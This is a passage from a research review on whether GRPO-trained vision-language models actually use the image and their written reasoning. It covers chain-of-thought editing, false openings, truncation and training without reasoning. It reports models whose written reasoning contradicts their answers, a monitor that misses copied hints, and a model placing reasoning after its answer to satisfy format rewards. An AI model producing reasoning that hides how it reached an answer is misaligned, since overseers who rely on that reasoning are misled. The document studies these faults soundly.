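| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

Without an image, the image-text model lost 4 points and the untrained model lost 22. With a blank image, they lost almost the same amount, 12.5 and 13.0 points respectively, so the first result is weaker evidence than it looks that GRPO taught the model to do without images. Part of the 18-point gap could arise because an untrained model may reply that it has received no image, which counts as a wrong answer, whereas GRPO trains a model always to choose an option, even if it has to guess.

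Two inconsistencies make these figures harder to rely on. The later study describes its "shuffled" condition as the original image cut into patches and rearranged, while the earlier one used an image from another question. Yet both studies report the same accuracies for the three models they share, so at least one description must be wrong. The later study also defines a benefit rate as the share of questions that a model gets right with the image and wrong without it. For all four models, this rate equals the accuracy with the image minus the accuracy without it. That could happen only if no model answered any question correctly without the image and wrongly with it, which is implausible over 400 questions.

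### Pairs in which the answer must change

A better test would use pairs of images for which the right answer always changes, like the find-and-bind plots of Ye and colleagues. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 687 such pairs for *VisualFLIP* by changing one detail in puzzles and mathematics problems, such as the number of objects or the position of a mirror.

They report pair accuracy (the share of pairs with both answers right) and a collapse rate. Among pairs in which the model gets at least one image right, the collapse rate is the share in which it gives the same answer to both. Both figures are needed, because a model that guesses at random among four options would have a collapse rate of 2/7, or 29%, but a pair accuracy of only about 6%.

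The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a pair accuracy of 9.2% and a collapse rate of 53.0%. Five models that other groups derived from it by reinforcement learning had pair accuracies of 7.1% to 10.6% and collapse rates of 42.6% to 53.0%. None was much better than the original at solving both images. But none repeated its answers more often, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning generally weakens grounding in the image. All five can use image tools such as cropping or zooming, so their results don't isolate the effect of ordinary GRPO.

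Larger and newer models do far better. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, reached a pair accuracy of 81.2% with a collapse rate of 7.3%. The 7B models therefore score low because of their own limits, not because the pairs are flawed.

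## Editing the written reasoning to see whether the answer follows

Swapping the image shows whether an answer depends on the picture, but not whether it depends on the written steps. To test that, researchers keep the image and question the same, edit the chain of thought, and let the model finish its response. If the model computes its answer from the steps, a meaningful edit should change the answer to the value the edit implies.

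In the triangle problem, the model reads an angle of 40° off the diagram, subtracts it from 180 and halves the result. Suppose a researcher changes the 40 to 50, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model answers 65, which follows from the edited angle, it has probably used the edited step. If it still answers 70, it must have got the angle from somewhere else, most likely the diagram. If it answers 58, the edit has changed the answer, but nothing suggests that the model followed the edited step. A test that counts every changed answer as a success would treat 58 and 65 alike.

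### Consistency, step dependence and faithfulness

Researchers use "faithfulness" for at least three properties. Answer consistency means that the reasoning's conclusion matches the final answer, and it is the easiest to check because it only requires comparing the two. Step dependence means that the answer depends on the written steps, so testing it requires editing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. The strictest is faithfulness to the internal computation, which means that the written steps describe the process inside the network that produced the answer.

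A model can have the first two properties and lack the third. It might recognise a familiar type of triangle, settle on 70 at once and then write a derivation that ends in 70, so its response is consistent. If someone changes the 40 in the derivation to 50, the model may well answer 65, because it can do the arithmetic when the text requires it. That answer doesn't show that the model used arithmetic to get the original 70.

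It is also unclear how a good model should respond to a false step. Suppose a scan shows a distended stomach, and a researcher inserts the sentence "The stomach is not distended" into the model's reasoning. If the model then answers "No", it is using its written steps but is wrong about the scan. Ignoring the sentence and answering "Yes" would be correct, but the written reasoning would then support the opposite answer, and a doctor reading it would not learn why the model answered "Yes". To avoid both problems, the model has to notice the mistake, correct it in writing and then answer "Yes", which is only possible if the test lets it write more after the edit.

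### False openings and false captions

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five models: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. Other groups had derived these models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO or similar methods, in most cases after SFT. The test questions came from five datasets about counting and spatial relations, including CV-Bench.

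For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and wrote a short text supporting it. For example, when the question was whether a lamp is above a table, the false text restated the question and added that, according to the image, the lamp is not above the table. In one condition, the researchers put this text at the start of the model's chain of thought and had the model continue from there. In another, they put a similar sentence before the question as a caption.

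False openings and false captions both lowered accuracy substantially. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers added doubt, such as "But I think" after a false opening or a warning that the caption could be wrong. The content of the text caused the drop, since a neutral caption ("This is an image.") made hardly any difference and a true caption raised accuracy. Adding doubt to a true caption lowered accuracy again, so the models seem to have responded to the wording without checking the captions against the image.

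When Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure", the five models chose it after false openings on only 0.7% to 8.4% of questions on average, so they weren't simply unsure and forced to guess, either.

The researchers had a language model, Qwen3-32B, judge whether the last conclusion in the reasoning matched the final answer. They checked this judge against people on 600 responses from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, two-thirds of which had false openings. Three people read each response, and the majority found 175 (29%) inconsistent. The judge found 208, including 41 that the human majority considered consistent, so it overstates inconsistency somewhat. Under the judging rules, a response that breaks off before its answer also counts as inconsistent, although that is a different fault from giving an answer that doesn't match the reasoning.

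The models that best withstood false openings were also the most inconsistent, even on ordinary questions with no false text. In one example, SpaceR had to locate some yellow apples, and the false opening placed them at the top of the image. The model's written reasoning also concluded that they were at the top, but it then answered "bottom right", which was correct.

According to the *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), Video-R1 and ViGoRL-Spatial, like SpaceR, tended to keep the correct answer despite a false opening if they gave that answer a high probability under normal conditions. That probability predicted which answers the models would keep, scoring 0.945 for SpaceR, 0.883 for Video-R1 and 0.805 for ViGoRL-Spatial on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits the idea that their answers come mostly from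 a reading of the image that the written reasoning doesn't control.

For VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the same score was only 0.611 and 0.637. A false opening to the reasoning pushed the probability they gave the correct option close to zero, and they usually followed the false reasoning to a wrong answer. Because their answers depended on the text, they were easy to mislead about the image.

Some responses contained explicit corrections, but these do not prove that the model rechecked the image. When the reasoning opened by placing a boat far from some potted plants, Vision-R1 wrote "Wait, no, wait" and concluded that they were next to each other, but it supported the correction by quoting a made-up description of the image. Other corrections relied on general knowledge, for example that a kite usually flies high and so is unlikely to be lower than a volleyball.

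False captions produced fewer inconsistent responses than false openings, though in roughly 10–15% of all responses the answer was still correct but did not match the reasoning. Models that answered correctly had usually described the scene afresh without mentioning the caption. Wrong answers usually came with reasoning that accepted the caption and agreed with the answer, so high consistency in this condition partly reflects the false caption's influence on the whole response.

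### Following an edit or breaking down

Multiple-choice answers make it hard to see whether a model has followed a false statement or just become confused. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test in which the model had to draw a box around an object, which shows where the answer moved. They used 9,602 descriptions of objects in photographs and added a false statement about which side of the image the object was on. They then measured how much the predicted box overlapped with the correct one, and how often the box moved in the false direction:

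| Model | Loss of overlap, false caption | Moved in false direction | Loss of overlap, false opening | Moved in false direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (original) | 6% | 34% | not tested | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 31% | 22% | 40% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 32% | 11% | 33% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 57% | 80% | 45% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 70% | 19% | 40% |

A false opening seems to have disrupted SpaceR more than it steered it. The model lost 80% of its overlap, but its boxes moved in the false direction only 45% of the time, about what random movement would produce. Video-R1's 70% after a false caption is better evidence that the answer follows the written reasoning.

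VLAA-Thinker withstood false captions about as well as the original Qwen2.5-VL. Vision-R1 lost more overlap, and SpaceR and Video-R1 lost far more. The four RL-trained models used different data, and most had also gone through SFT, so we can't tell from the table whether reinforcement learning caused the difference. The table has no false-opening result for the original model, because it wasn't trained to write its reasoning in the required format.

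### Closed models and a different way of inserting text

Zhao and colleagues repeated the question-answering tests with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models lost less accuracy than the open ones, and their reasoning agreed with their answers more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and the hardest to mislead.

Gemini 2.5 Pro often detected conflicts between a caption and its image but resolved them inconsistently. When the caption gave the number of cats as two, the model identified one as a reflection in glass and correctly answered one. When the caption gave the number of bananas as zero, the model counted four, concluded that it was supposed to accept the caption as a premise, and answered zero. That answer follows from the written reasoning but is wrong about the image, though one could defend it as a reasonable guess about what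 the user wanted.

The comparison between open and closed models is weaker for false openings, because the researchers could place text directly in an open model's chain of thought but had to put it in a closed model's prompt and insist that the model continue from it. A closed model could therefore treat the text as a claim by the user, which may be easier to reject than a sentence that appears to be its own. The researchers also left out responses in which a closed model refused or gave no answer. The gap between open and closed models under false captions is more convincing, because captions go in the prompt for both.

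### Consistency during GRPO training

The five public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of GRPO, so Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it at intervals. They sampled eight responses per question and used no KL penalty. A response in the right format earned a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0.1 if it was wrong. The training set had 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions, and a second version added 2,100 problems from Geometry3K.

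Accuracy generally rose during training while the reasoning became less consistent with the answers, both on ordinary questions and on questions with false text. Adding geometry problems, where a right answer usually requires a sound derivation, improved accuracy on most benchmarks but didn't prevent the loss of consistency. Mixing true and false captions and openings into the training data didn't prevent it either, but a reward for consistency did keep the reasoning consistent with the answers.

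This may be because GRPO gives a response full credit for picking the right option, even if its reasoning supports a different one. If the model gets better at choosing an option directly from the image, its accuracy rises whether or not the written reasoning improves. A KL penalty might have kept the reasoning text closer to the base model's, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

Accuracy under false openings also rose during training. This could mean that the model became more resistant to misleading text, but given the drift in consistency, it could equally mean that the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning.

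Zhao and colleagues observed that runs with different random seeds sometimes differed more than runs with different training data, so it's uncertain how much consistency another run might lose. Their results are still good evidence that ordinary GRPO can reduce consistency, and they agree with the inconsistencies that Pan and colleagues had noticed in MedVLM-R1.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can also test the steps without adding anything false. They let the model finish its chain of thought, then cut the text off after each step and ask the model to answer from what remains. If the later steps matter, accuracy should rise as researchers keep more of them.

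In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how the accuracy of 18 VLMs changed as more of their written reasoning was restored. On MathVerse, accuracy rose steadily for reasoning-trained models but changed much less for instruction-tuned ones. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, most models were already accurate after very few steps, and the remaining steps added little.

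They also compared each model's answer before any reasoning with its answer afterwards. Their measure, net gain, is

$$\text{net gain}=\frac{N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}}{N_{\text{wrong before}}}-\frac{N_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{right before}}}$$

where each $N$ is a number of problems. The table gives the results for two 8B versions of Qwen3-VL on 436 MathVerse problems. The Instruct version has ordinary instruction tuning, and the Thinking version has training in long reasoning. The last column follows from the reported counts.

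| Problems and model | Right before reasoning | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text and diagram, Instruct | 272 | 338 | 96 | 30 | 0.48 |
| Full text and diagram, Thinking | 127 | 307 | 185 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Everything in the image, Instruct | 153 | 252 | 146 | 47 | 0.21 |
| Everything in the image, Thinking | 108 | 254 | 162 | 16 | 0.35 |

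With full text, reasoning raised the number of correct answers by 180 for the Thinking model and by only 66 for the Instruct model. But without reasoning, the Thinking model got only 127 right, little better than the roughly 109 expected from guessing among four options, perhaps because its training had always let it reason first. Reasoning corrected about the same share of each model's initial mistakes, 60% for Thinking and 59% for Instruct. The Thinking model's clearer advantage is that its reasoning seldom changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

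The Thinking model solved 31 fewer problems than the Instruct model with full text and two more when everything was in the image. The prompt's limit of five reasoning steps may have held it back. These figures show that the Thinking model depends more on its written steps, but not that it reasons better.

In an analysis without the five-step limit, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues recorded the step after which a model's preferred answer no longer changed. For correct answers, the median was step 6 for Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking and step 0, before any reasoning, for the Instruct version. The median was also step 0 for the thinking mode of InternVL3.5-8B, a model from another family, so at least half of its correct answers were settled before it began to write. Wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking had a median of step 1, so they tended to settle earlier than its correct ones.

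One geometry problem shows how an early mistake can persist. Two straight lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and the question asks for angle 2, which is opposite angle 1 and so also 50°. Before reasoning, the 32B Thinking model's top choice was the correct option. After the first step, its top choice changed to 130°. It then wrote that the two angles lie on a straight line and add up to 180°. The arithmetic was right, but the model had misread the diagram and never rechecked it.

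A model whose answer stays the same from step 0 may still use the later steps to check a correct first guess. The comparison between the two Qwen models also doesn't test GRPO, because the Thinking version's training combined SFT with a different form of reinforcement learning, and either could explain its greater use of later steps.

### One changed word in a medical explanation

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) make the most precise edits to reasoning about medical images. Their method, CoT-Mediate, changes one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as the side of the body, the size of a finding or whether the finding is present. They tested two medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med (7B) and Google's MedGemma (4B), on 1,000 VQA-RAD questions each, and based their main results on the roughly 500 closed questions in each set, nearly all of them yes/no.

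Suppose the question is whether there is a mass in the left lung. The model writes that there is a mass in the left lower lobe and answers "Yes". Another model, GPT-4o-mini, changes "left" to "right" and nothing else. It also records the answer implied by the edited text alone, which is now "No". If the edited text doesn't imply a different answer, the test excludes the question.

The researchers then give the model the same edited text in two ways. They either put it in a new prompt as evidence and tell the model to rely only on that evidence, or put it where the model's own reasoning would go and have the model generate only the answer. "No" counts as following the edit, and "Yes" means that the answer did not change when the reasoning did.

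| Edits followed | LLaVA-Med, shown as evidence | LLaVA-Med, in its own text | MedGemma, shown as evidence | MedGemma, in its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Finding present or absent | 42.4% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| Size | 17.5% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| Left or right | 3.4% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 47.4% |

Rewording the text while keeping every clinical fact the same changed 0.5% to 3.3% of answers, so the models responded to the meaning of the edits. When the edit was in their own text, both models followed it more than half the time.

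LLaVA-Med, however, would most likely still answer "Yes" after the left/right edit in the example. It followed only 5 of 29 such edits in its own text, and MedGemma followed 18 of 38. Bhowal and colleagues suspect that the models represent left and right poorly. The edits could also be flawed. If a question asked only whether there was a mass, a model would be right to keep its "Yes" after an edit moved the mass to the other lung. GPT-4o-mini decided what each edit implied, and no radiologist checked its decisions.

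LLaVA-Med followed 73.5% of edits in its own reasoning, but only 16.0% when a prompt presented the same text as "your own earlier finding". This strengthens the doubt about the closed models Zhao and colleagues tested, whose apparent resistance could come partly from receiving the false openings through the prompt.

When Bhowal and colleagues showed MedGemma the edits as evidence, its accuracy on yes/no questions also fell, from 71.8% to 47.6%, as 172 right answers became wrong and 46 wrong ones became right. The model was slightly less likely to change its answer when it had the scan. With a grey image in its place, the share of answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3%.

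In CoT-Mediate, Bhowal and colleagues tested each model as released, with no matching copy from before or after GRPO training. Their results show that small medical VLMs can depend on written steps, but not whether GRPO strengthens or weakens that dependence. Making the same edits to the written reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a GRPO-trained version of it would answer that question.

### Copying an answer from the text

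A model can follow an edit without reasoning if the edited text already contains the answer. Garcia (2026) showed this with text-only language models in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Written solutions to school mathematics problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia put errors into the last third of such solutions, the accuracy of a 3B model fell by 76 points, which would normally suggest that the model relies mostly on the last steps. When Garcia removed only the statement of the answer and repeated the test on the same 300 problems, the errors reduced accuracy by 4 points.

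In another test, Garcia kept every step correct and changed only the final line to a wrong answer. The accuracy of several 7B models dropped to zero or close to it because they repeated the wrong answer and ignored the correct steps above it. Larger models did this less often, with a 14B model repeating the wrong answer in 30% of cases and a 32B model in about 1%.

Copying the result from the last line doesn't mean that the steps were useless when the model wrote them. Garcia found that in fewer than 5% of cases, models had settled on their answer early while generating a solution. They may work through the steps as they write and then read the result off the last line. If editing that line changes the answer, that doesn't show that the model used the whole chain.

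The confound can also hide real dependence on the steps. If a researcher changes 40 to 50 in the triangle problem but leaves "The answer is 70" at the end, a model that copies will answer 70 and seem to ignore its steps. The control is to remove the stated answer and any later line that gives it away, so that the model must work out 65. Garcia also recommends testing the question without any chain, since a model that can solve it alone may not need the steps, and putting errors into each part of the chain in turn. On artificial problems whose solutions didn't restate the answer at the end, it was errors in the first third that lowered accuracy, by 77 points.

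The edits in the VLM experiments often come close to stating the answer. Zhao and colleagues' false openings give the wrong option outright. In CoT-Mediate, LLaVA-Med's reasoning averages only 10.7 words, and one example reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, editing that sentence amounts to editing the answer. This may be why both models most often followed edits about whether a finding was present. Most of the VLMs in these two studies have 4 to 8 billion parameters, close to the sizes at which Garcia found the most copying, although Garcia tested no models with images.

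A better medical edit would change a fact but leave the model to draw the conclusion. Suppose the reasoning gives the heart's width as 60% of the chest's width, and doctors treat anything above 50% as enlarged. A researcher could change 60 to 40 and delete the rest. The model would then have to apply the threshold to reach "No".

Models can also copy an answer from the prompt after working out a different one. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added misleading hints to MathVerse problems whose whole content was in the image. In one case, the written reasoning shows that Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking derived a length of 2√3, confirmed it by another method, and then chose a different option because the prompt said a professor had indicated it. Another VLM that read the reasoning could often detect a hint's influence on the Thinking models if it was told to look for hints. When it wasn't told about them,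 it was less able to distinguish answers based on the text from answers based on the image, because long, fluent reasoning made a copied answer look as if it came from the diagram.

### Replacing the whole explanation

*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) tests models that compare several medical images, such as an earlier and a later scan, write an explanation and then draw a box around the relevant region instead of answering a multiple-choice question. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, from 0 to 100. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different task, the score fell by 12.2 points.

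The model in that test was trained with SFT on written explanations but not with GRPO, so the result can't show how GRPO affects the answer's dependence on the written steps. A larger model that had already been given the correct box wrote those explanations, so they justify a known answer rather than record a search for it.

With their own explanations, the SFT models score between 75 and 77 on average, so a model that loses 12 points still places most of its boxes well after reading an explanation for a different task. Because that explanation doesn't imply any particular box, the drop shows only that irrelevant text can disrupt the answer, as with SpaceR's boxes. Testing whether the box follows the reasoning would require an explanation that points to a specific wrong region.

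## Training and answering without written reasoning

Researchers can also leave out the written steps and see whether accuracy falls. They can take a model that GRPO has trained to reason first and make it answer immediately. This shows how much the finished model relies on its steps, although it may score lower than it could because it wasn't trained to answer that way. They can also train a second copy that never writes steps, which shows whether writing them helped the model learn. In the triangle problem, a model trained to derive 70 step by step might fail when forced to answer at once, while a copy trained to answer directly might get it right.

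### Skipping the steps at test

Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning in the five models from their editing experiments. They filled the space for the chain of thought with a stock phrase ending "This should be the final answer", so that the model had only the answer left to write. Each cell gives accuracy (%) with reasoning and then without it:

| Questions | Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SpaceR | Video-R1 | Vision-R1 | VLAA-Thinker | ViGoRL-Spatial |
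|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | 55.25 | 56.66 → 55.26 | 56.56 → 56.84 | 54.22 → 53.67 | 57.59 → 56.41 | 53.27 → 54.55 |
| CV-Bench | 78.60 | 78.12 → 76.84 | 72.68 → 73.00 | 73.84 → 73.20 | 77.01 → 77.50 | 82.29 → 83.81 |
| Spatial-MM, objects | 69.99 | 72.24 → 72.11 | 69.47 → 68.96 | 68.70 → 66.45 | 71.40 → 71.14 | 70.37 → 71.34 |
| Spatial-MM, multi-step | 61.17 | 54.37 → 60.52 | 50.16 → 49.19 | 54.37 → 54.37 | 58.25 → 59.55 | 55.99 → 61.17 |
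| WhatsUp | 96.89 | 96.75 → 96.66 | 94.57 → 93.86 | 95.04 → 95.23 | 97.44 → 98.01 | 94.43 → 96.71 |

Without written reasoning, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. Most of the changes were smaller than two points.

The two largest gains came on the multi-step spatial questions, where reasoning should help most. SpaceR rose from 54.37% to 60.52% without written reasoning, and ViGoRL-Spatial rose by about five points. The percentages fit a set of 309 questions, which would make SpaceR's gain 19 questions. The original model scored 61.17%, higher than any of the five models when they reasoned. SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial seem to have kept the original model's ability to answer these questions but to get some of them wrong when they reason.

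In Zhao and colleagues' table, the average change, ignoring direction, was 2.2 points for ViGoRL-Spatial and 1.8 for SpaceR, but 0.6 for Video-R1 and 0.7 for Vision-R1. This contradicts their remark that Video-R1 and Vision-R1 changed most, and VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial very little.

The models became less certain when they answered without written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues measured the entropy of the answer tokens, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. Entropy rose for all five models on all four datasets they report. On CV-Bench, it rose from 0.15 to 4.13 for Video-R1 and from 0.29 to 0.62 for ViGoRL-Spatial, even though ViGoRL-Spatial's accuracy improved. SpaceR's values are above 10 in both conditions, which would mean an even spread over more than a thousand tokens and is hard to reconcile with its accuracy.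 Written reasoning therefore makes these models more confident without reliably making them more accurate.

### Never training the steps

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, trained Qwen2-VL with GRPO at 2 and 7 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning. The models trained to reason received the usual rewards for format and correctness. The others were prompted for the answer alone and received a reward of 1 only if their whole output matched the stored answer, so an output that included any reasoning received 0.

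| Test | 2B, with reasoning | 2B, without | 7B, with reasoning | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (11 datasets at 2B, 4 at 7B) | 81.25% | 84.39% | 77.29% | 81.93% |
| CV-Bench (spatial) | 70.36% | 76.76% | 80.36% | 80.67% |
| PuzzleVQA | 52.50% | 70.85% | 66.60% | 80.65% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 27.72% | 29.17% | 24.78% | 29.39% |
| MathVista | 44.90% | 48.80% | 64.60% | 59.10% |
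| MathVision | 16.45% | 13.49% | 21.71% | 18.09% |

In classification, where the model picks an object's class from a list, training without reasoning worked better at both model sizes. At 2B, it gave better results on nine of the eleven datasets, the same result on one and a worse result on one. The largest gain was in identifying car models, where accuracy rose from 80.24% to 92.50%. Recognising a car doesn't divide naturally into steps, and even the models trained to reason began giving much shorter responses during training, just as their rewards jumped. Training without reasoning also took less time, falling from 1,587 minutes to 94 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs.

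*Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) used this kind of training for species recognition. The training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 39.73% to 44.35% on plants and from 40.26% to 46.25% on animals. The study didn't include a version trained with written reasoning, so it shows only that a model can improve without it.

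In mathematics, the 7B model did better with written reasoning. On MathVista, it scored 12 points higher with reasoning on word problems, which need the most calculation, and the same either way on textbook questions. The 2B model scored higher on MathVista overall without reasoning, but solved more word problems with reasoning. Li and colleagues read the 2B model's responses and found most of the reasoning trivial. The MathVision percentages fit a set of 304 questions, so the gaps on that test are only 9 and 11 questions. Each condition used one random seed.

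Puzzles usually take reasoning, but a model could do well on PuzzleVQA by learning the recurring types, because the same program generated the training puzzles. The puzzle results therefore may not be an exception. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, which has different puzzles, no version reached 30%.

Li and colleagues also gave the models trained to reason an empty reasoning block at test. This improved their scores on CV-Bench and the puzzles but left them far behind the copies trained to answer without reasoning. So on these tasks, the written steps lowered scores mainly by making training less effective. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning before the answer slows learning, which is plausible because the answer then depends on whatever steps the model samples.

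### What equal accuracy can mean

If a model does as well without its written steps, it may have been choosing the answer first and writing the steps to match. It's also possible that the task needs no steps, or that it does need them but the network carries them out internally before producing the first token of the answer.

The editing experiments help test the first explanation. VLAA-Thinker's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points when Zhao and colleagues suppressed its reasoning, but a false opening to its reasoning usually led it to a wrong answer. Its written steps can therefore change its answer, even though it does about as well without them. SpaceR fits the first explanation better, because it often gave the right answer after reasoning towards a wrong one.

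Li and colleagues also trained a version that answers first and reasons afterwards, so the written reasoning can't contribute to the answer. At 7B, this version scored 62.00% on MathVista, about halfway between the version that never reasoned (59.10%) and the one that reasoned first (64.60%). On MathVision, it tied with the version that reasoned first. If these differences are more than noise, practice at writing reasoning improved the model's direct answers.

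However, a network does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so an immediate answer gets much less computation than one that follows a long derivation. That would explain why leaving out the reasoning hurt the 7B model's performance most on word problems. If the network does the steps internally, its direct answers should also get worse as the number of steps grows, which could be tested with increasingly long geometry problems.

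A model can also start answering first without being asked to. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that wrote its reasoning after its answer, even when the researchers added a strict format reward to enforce the opposite order. Reasoning written after the answer could not have contributed to it. Sometimes the model copied the reasoning after the answer so that the required tags would contain it.

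### Learning when to skip the steps

When Li and colleagues let their models decide during GRPO whether to reason, each model settled on one approach for a whole task rather than choosing question by question. In mathematics, the 2B model stopped reasoning and the 7B model always reasoned, which was the better choice for each on MathVista.

In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to decide for each question whether to write out its reasoning. Their method, TON, starts with SFT on examples of written reasoning, with a random half of them replaced by an empty block. GRPO then rewards correct answers with or without reasoning. The SFT stage is necessary because GRPO can reinforce only what a model samples. When they only told a model in the prompt that it could skip the reasoning, it skipped it twice on geometry problems and never on phone navigation.

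They compared TON with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL:

| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, TON | Response length, GRPO | Response length, TON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects (CLEVR), 3B | 93.5% | 98.5% | 227 | 28 |
| Geometry (GeoQA), 3B | 37% | 51% | 272 | 96 |
| Geometry (GeoQA), 7B | 44% | 61% | 1,069 | 112 |

The geometry gains are the most striking but the least reliable, because Wang and colleagues tested the models on the same 1,000 problems they had used for training. Unlike the GRPO models, TON also had an SFT stage on geometry problems with their answers. In one example, a line touches a circle, one angle is 36°, and the question asks for another. TON left its reasoning empty and correctly answered 27, while the GRPO model wrote a long, muddled derivation and answered 54. TON may have worked out (90 − 36)/2 internally or remembered the answer, and finding out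 which would require testing it on new problems.

The phone-navigation comparison is fairer, because both 3B models had an SFT stage. The model sees a screenshot and must choose the next action. TON and GRPO both got the exact action right 59% of the time, but TON wrote about a quarter as much reasoning per task. But in a separate comparison, a model trained with GRPO to reason chose the right type of action 74% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained without reasoning. These results suggest that some steps of a phone task need thought and most don't.

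Chen et al. (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, instead rewarded models for thinking more. This helped on complicated visual tasks but hurt performance on simple ones. *ThinkWise* (2026) trains models to decide when to think based on a problem's difficulty and visual demands.

### Longer reasoning and the image

A model may write too much reasoning even on questions where reasoning helps. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three reasoning-trained models (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1) at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose over the early part of the reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it later fell more than two points below its peak.

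GPT-5 then sorted Vision-R1's errors by cause, attributing 55.23% to misreading the image and 33.05% to faulty logic. Tian and colleagues counted an error as recoverable if the model had given the right answer at any earlier interruption. They report that 32.35% of the misreadings were recoverable, but elsewhere they say that most were. The two statements would be consistent if 32.35% were a share of all errors.

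Lucky guesses can inflate this count, as they can pass@k. A model that made a new random guess among four options at each of five interruptions would be right at least once 76% of the time. Tian and colleagues call the count a loose metric. The fall in average accuracy is better evidence that long reasoning does harm, because lucky guesses can't produce it.

Tian and colleagues attribute this to "visual forgetting". When a language model predicts a token, its attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes. They found that in Vision-R1's response to one randomly chosen MathVerse problem, the share of attention on the image tokens fell almost to nothing as the response went on.

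Some decline in attention to the image is inevitable as the response grows, because the image and text share the attention. If attention were spread evenly, an image of 1,024 tokens would receive 91% of it alongside 100 text tokens and 48% alongside 1,100. Low attention to the image late in a response also needn't mean that the model has lost the image's information, which may already be in the text. If the model has correctly written that the angle is 40°, it can finish the triangle problem without the diagram.

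To reverse the decline, Tian and colleagues either inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning or added a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both methods raised attention to the image and reduced the late loss of accuracy. Repeating the image worked better, bringing accuracy about 1.5 points above that of ordinary reasoning. These results support their explanation more directly than the attention curve does, but the small gain suggests that forgetting the image causes only a small part of the models' errors.

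Their lasting remedy, VAPO, changes the training. GPT-5 writes true and false statements about each training image without seeing the question. At 20 random points in a response, the procedure asks the model whether one of these statements is true. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+R_{\text{format}}+0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}}=1]\cdot\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

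where $s_k$ is 1 if the model judges statement $k$ correctly and 0 otherwise, $a_k$ is the position of the check, and $T$ is the length of the response. The weights put almost half of the emphasis on the last 30% of the response, where forgetting should be worst. Only correct answers earn the extra reward, so the model can't collect it by writing very short reasoning and getting the answer wrong.

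The 7B model trained with VAPO averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for Vision-R1, the best of the earlier open models of similar size tested. On four general benchmarks, it averaged 63.1% and Vision-R1 59.9%. The models had different training data, so the fairer comparison is with VAPO without the checks, which amounts to ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy rose as Tian and colleagues added checks and levelled off at about 20 checks, so the checks seem to account for some of the gain.

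### Medical questions

Questions about medical images are often about recognition, and the visual details are hard to put into words. Written reasoning has helped least under these two conditions. *Med-R1* compares GRPO with and without written reasoning on Qwen2-VL-2B, using OmniMedVQA's multiple-choice questions. With each method, the researchers trained eight models, one per image type, and tested each on all eight types. Average accuracy was 69.91% with reasoning and 72.48% without.

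Training without reasoning gave higher scores on seven of the eight image types, with the largest gain on CT scans (from 66.30% to 72.19%). Accuracy fell only on ultrasound, from 57.31% to 54.43%. When the researchers divided the data by question type, the averages were almost equal, at 74.64% with reasoning and 75.22% without. Models trained on diagnosis questions did slightly better with reasoning.

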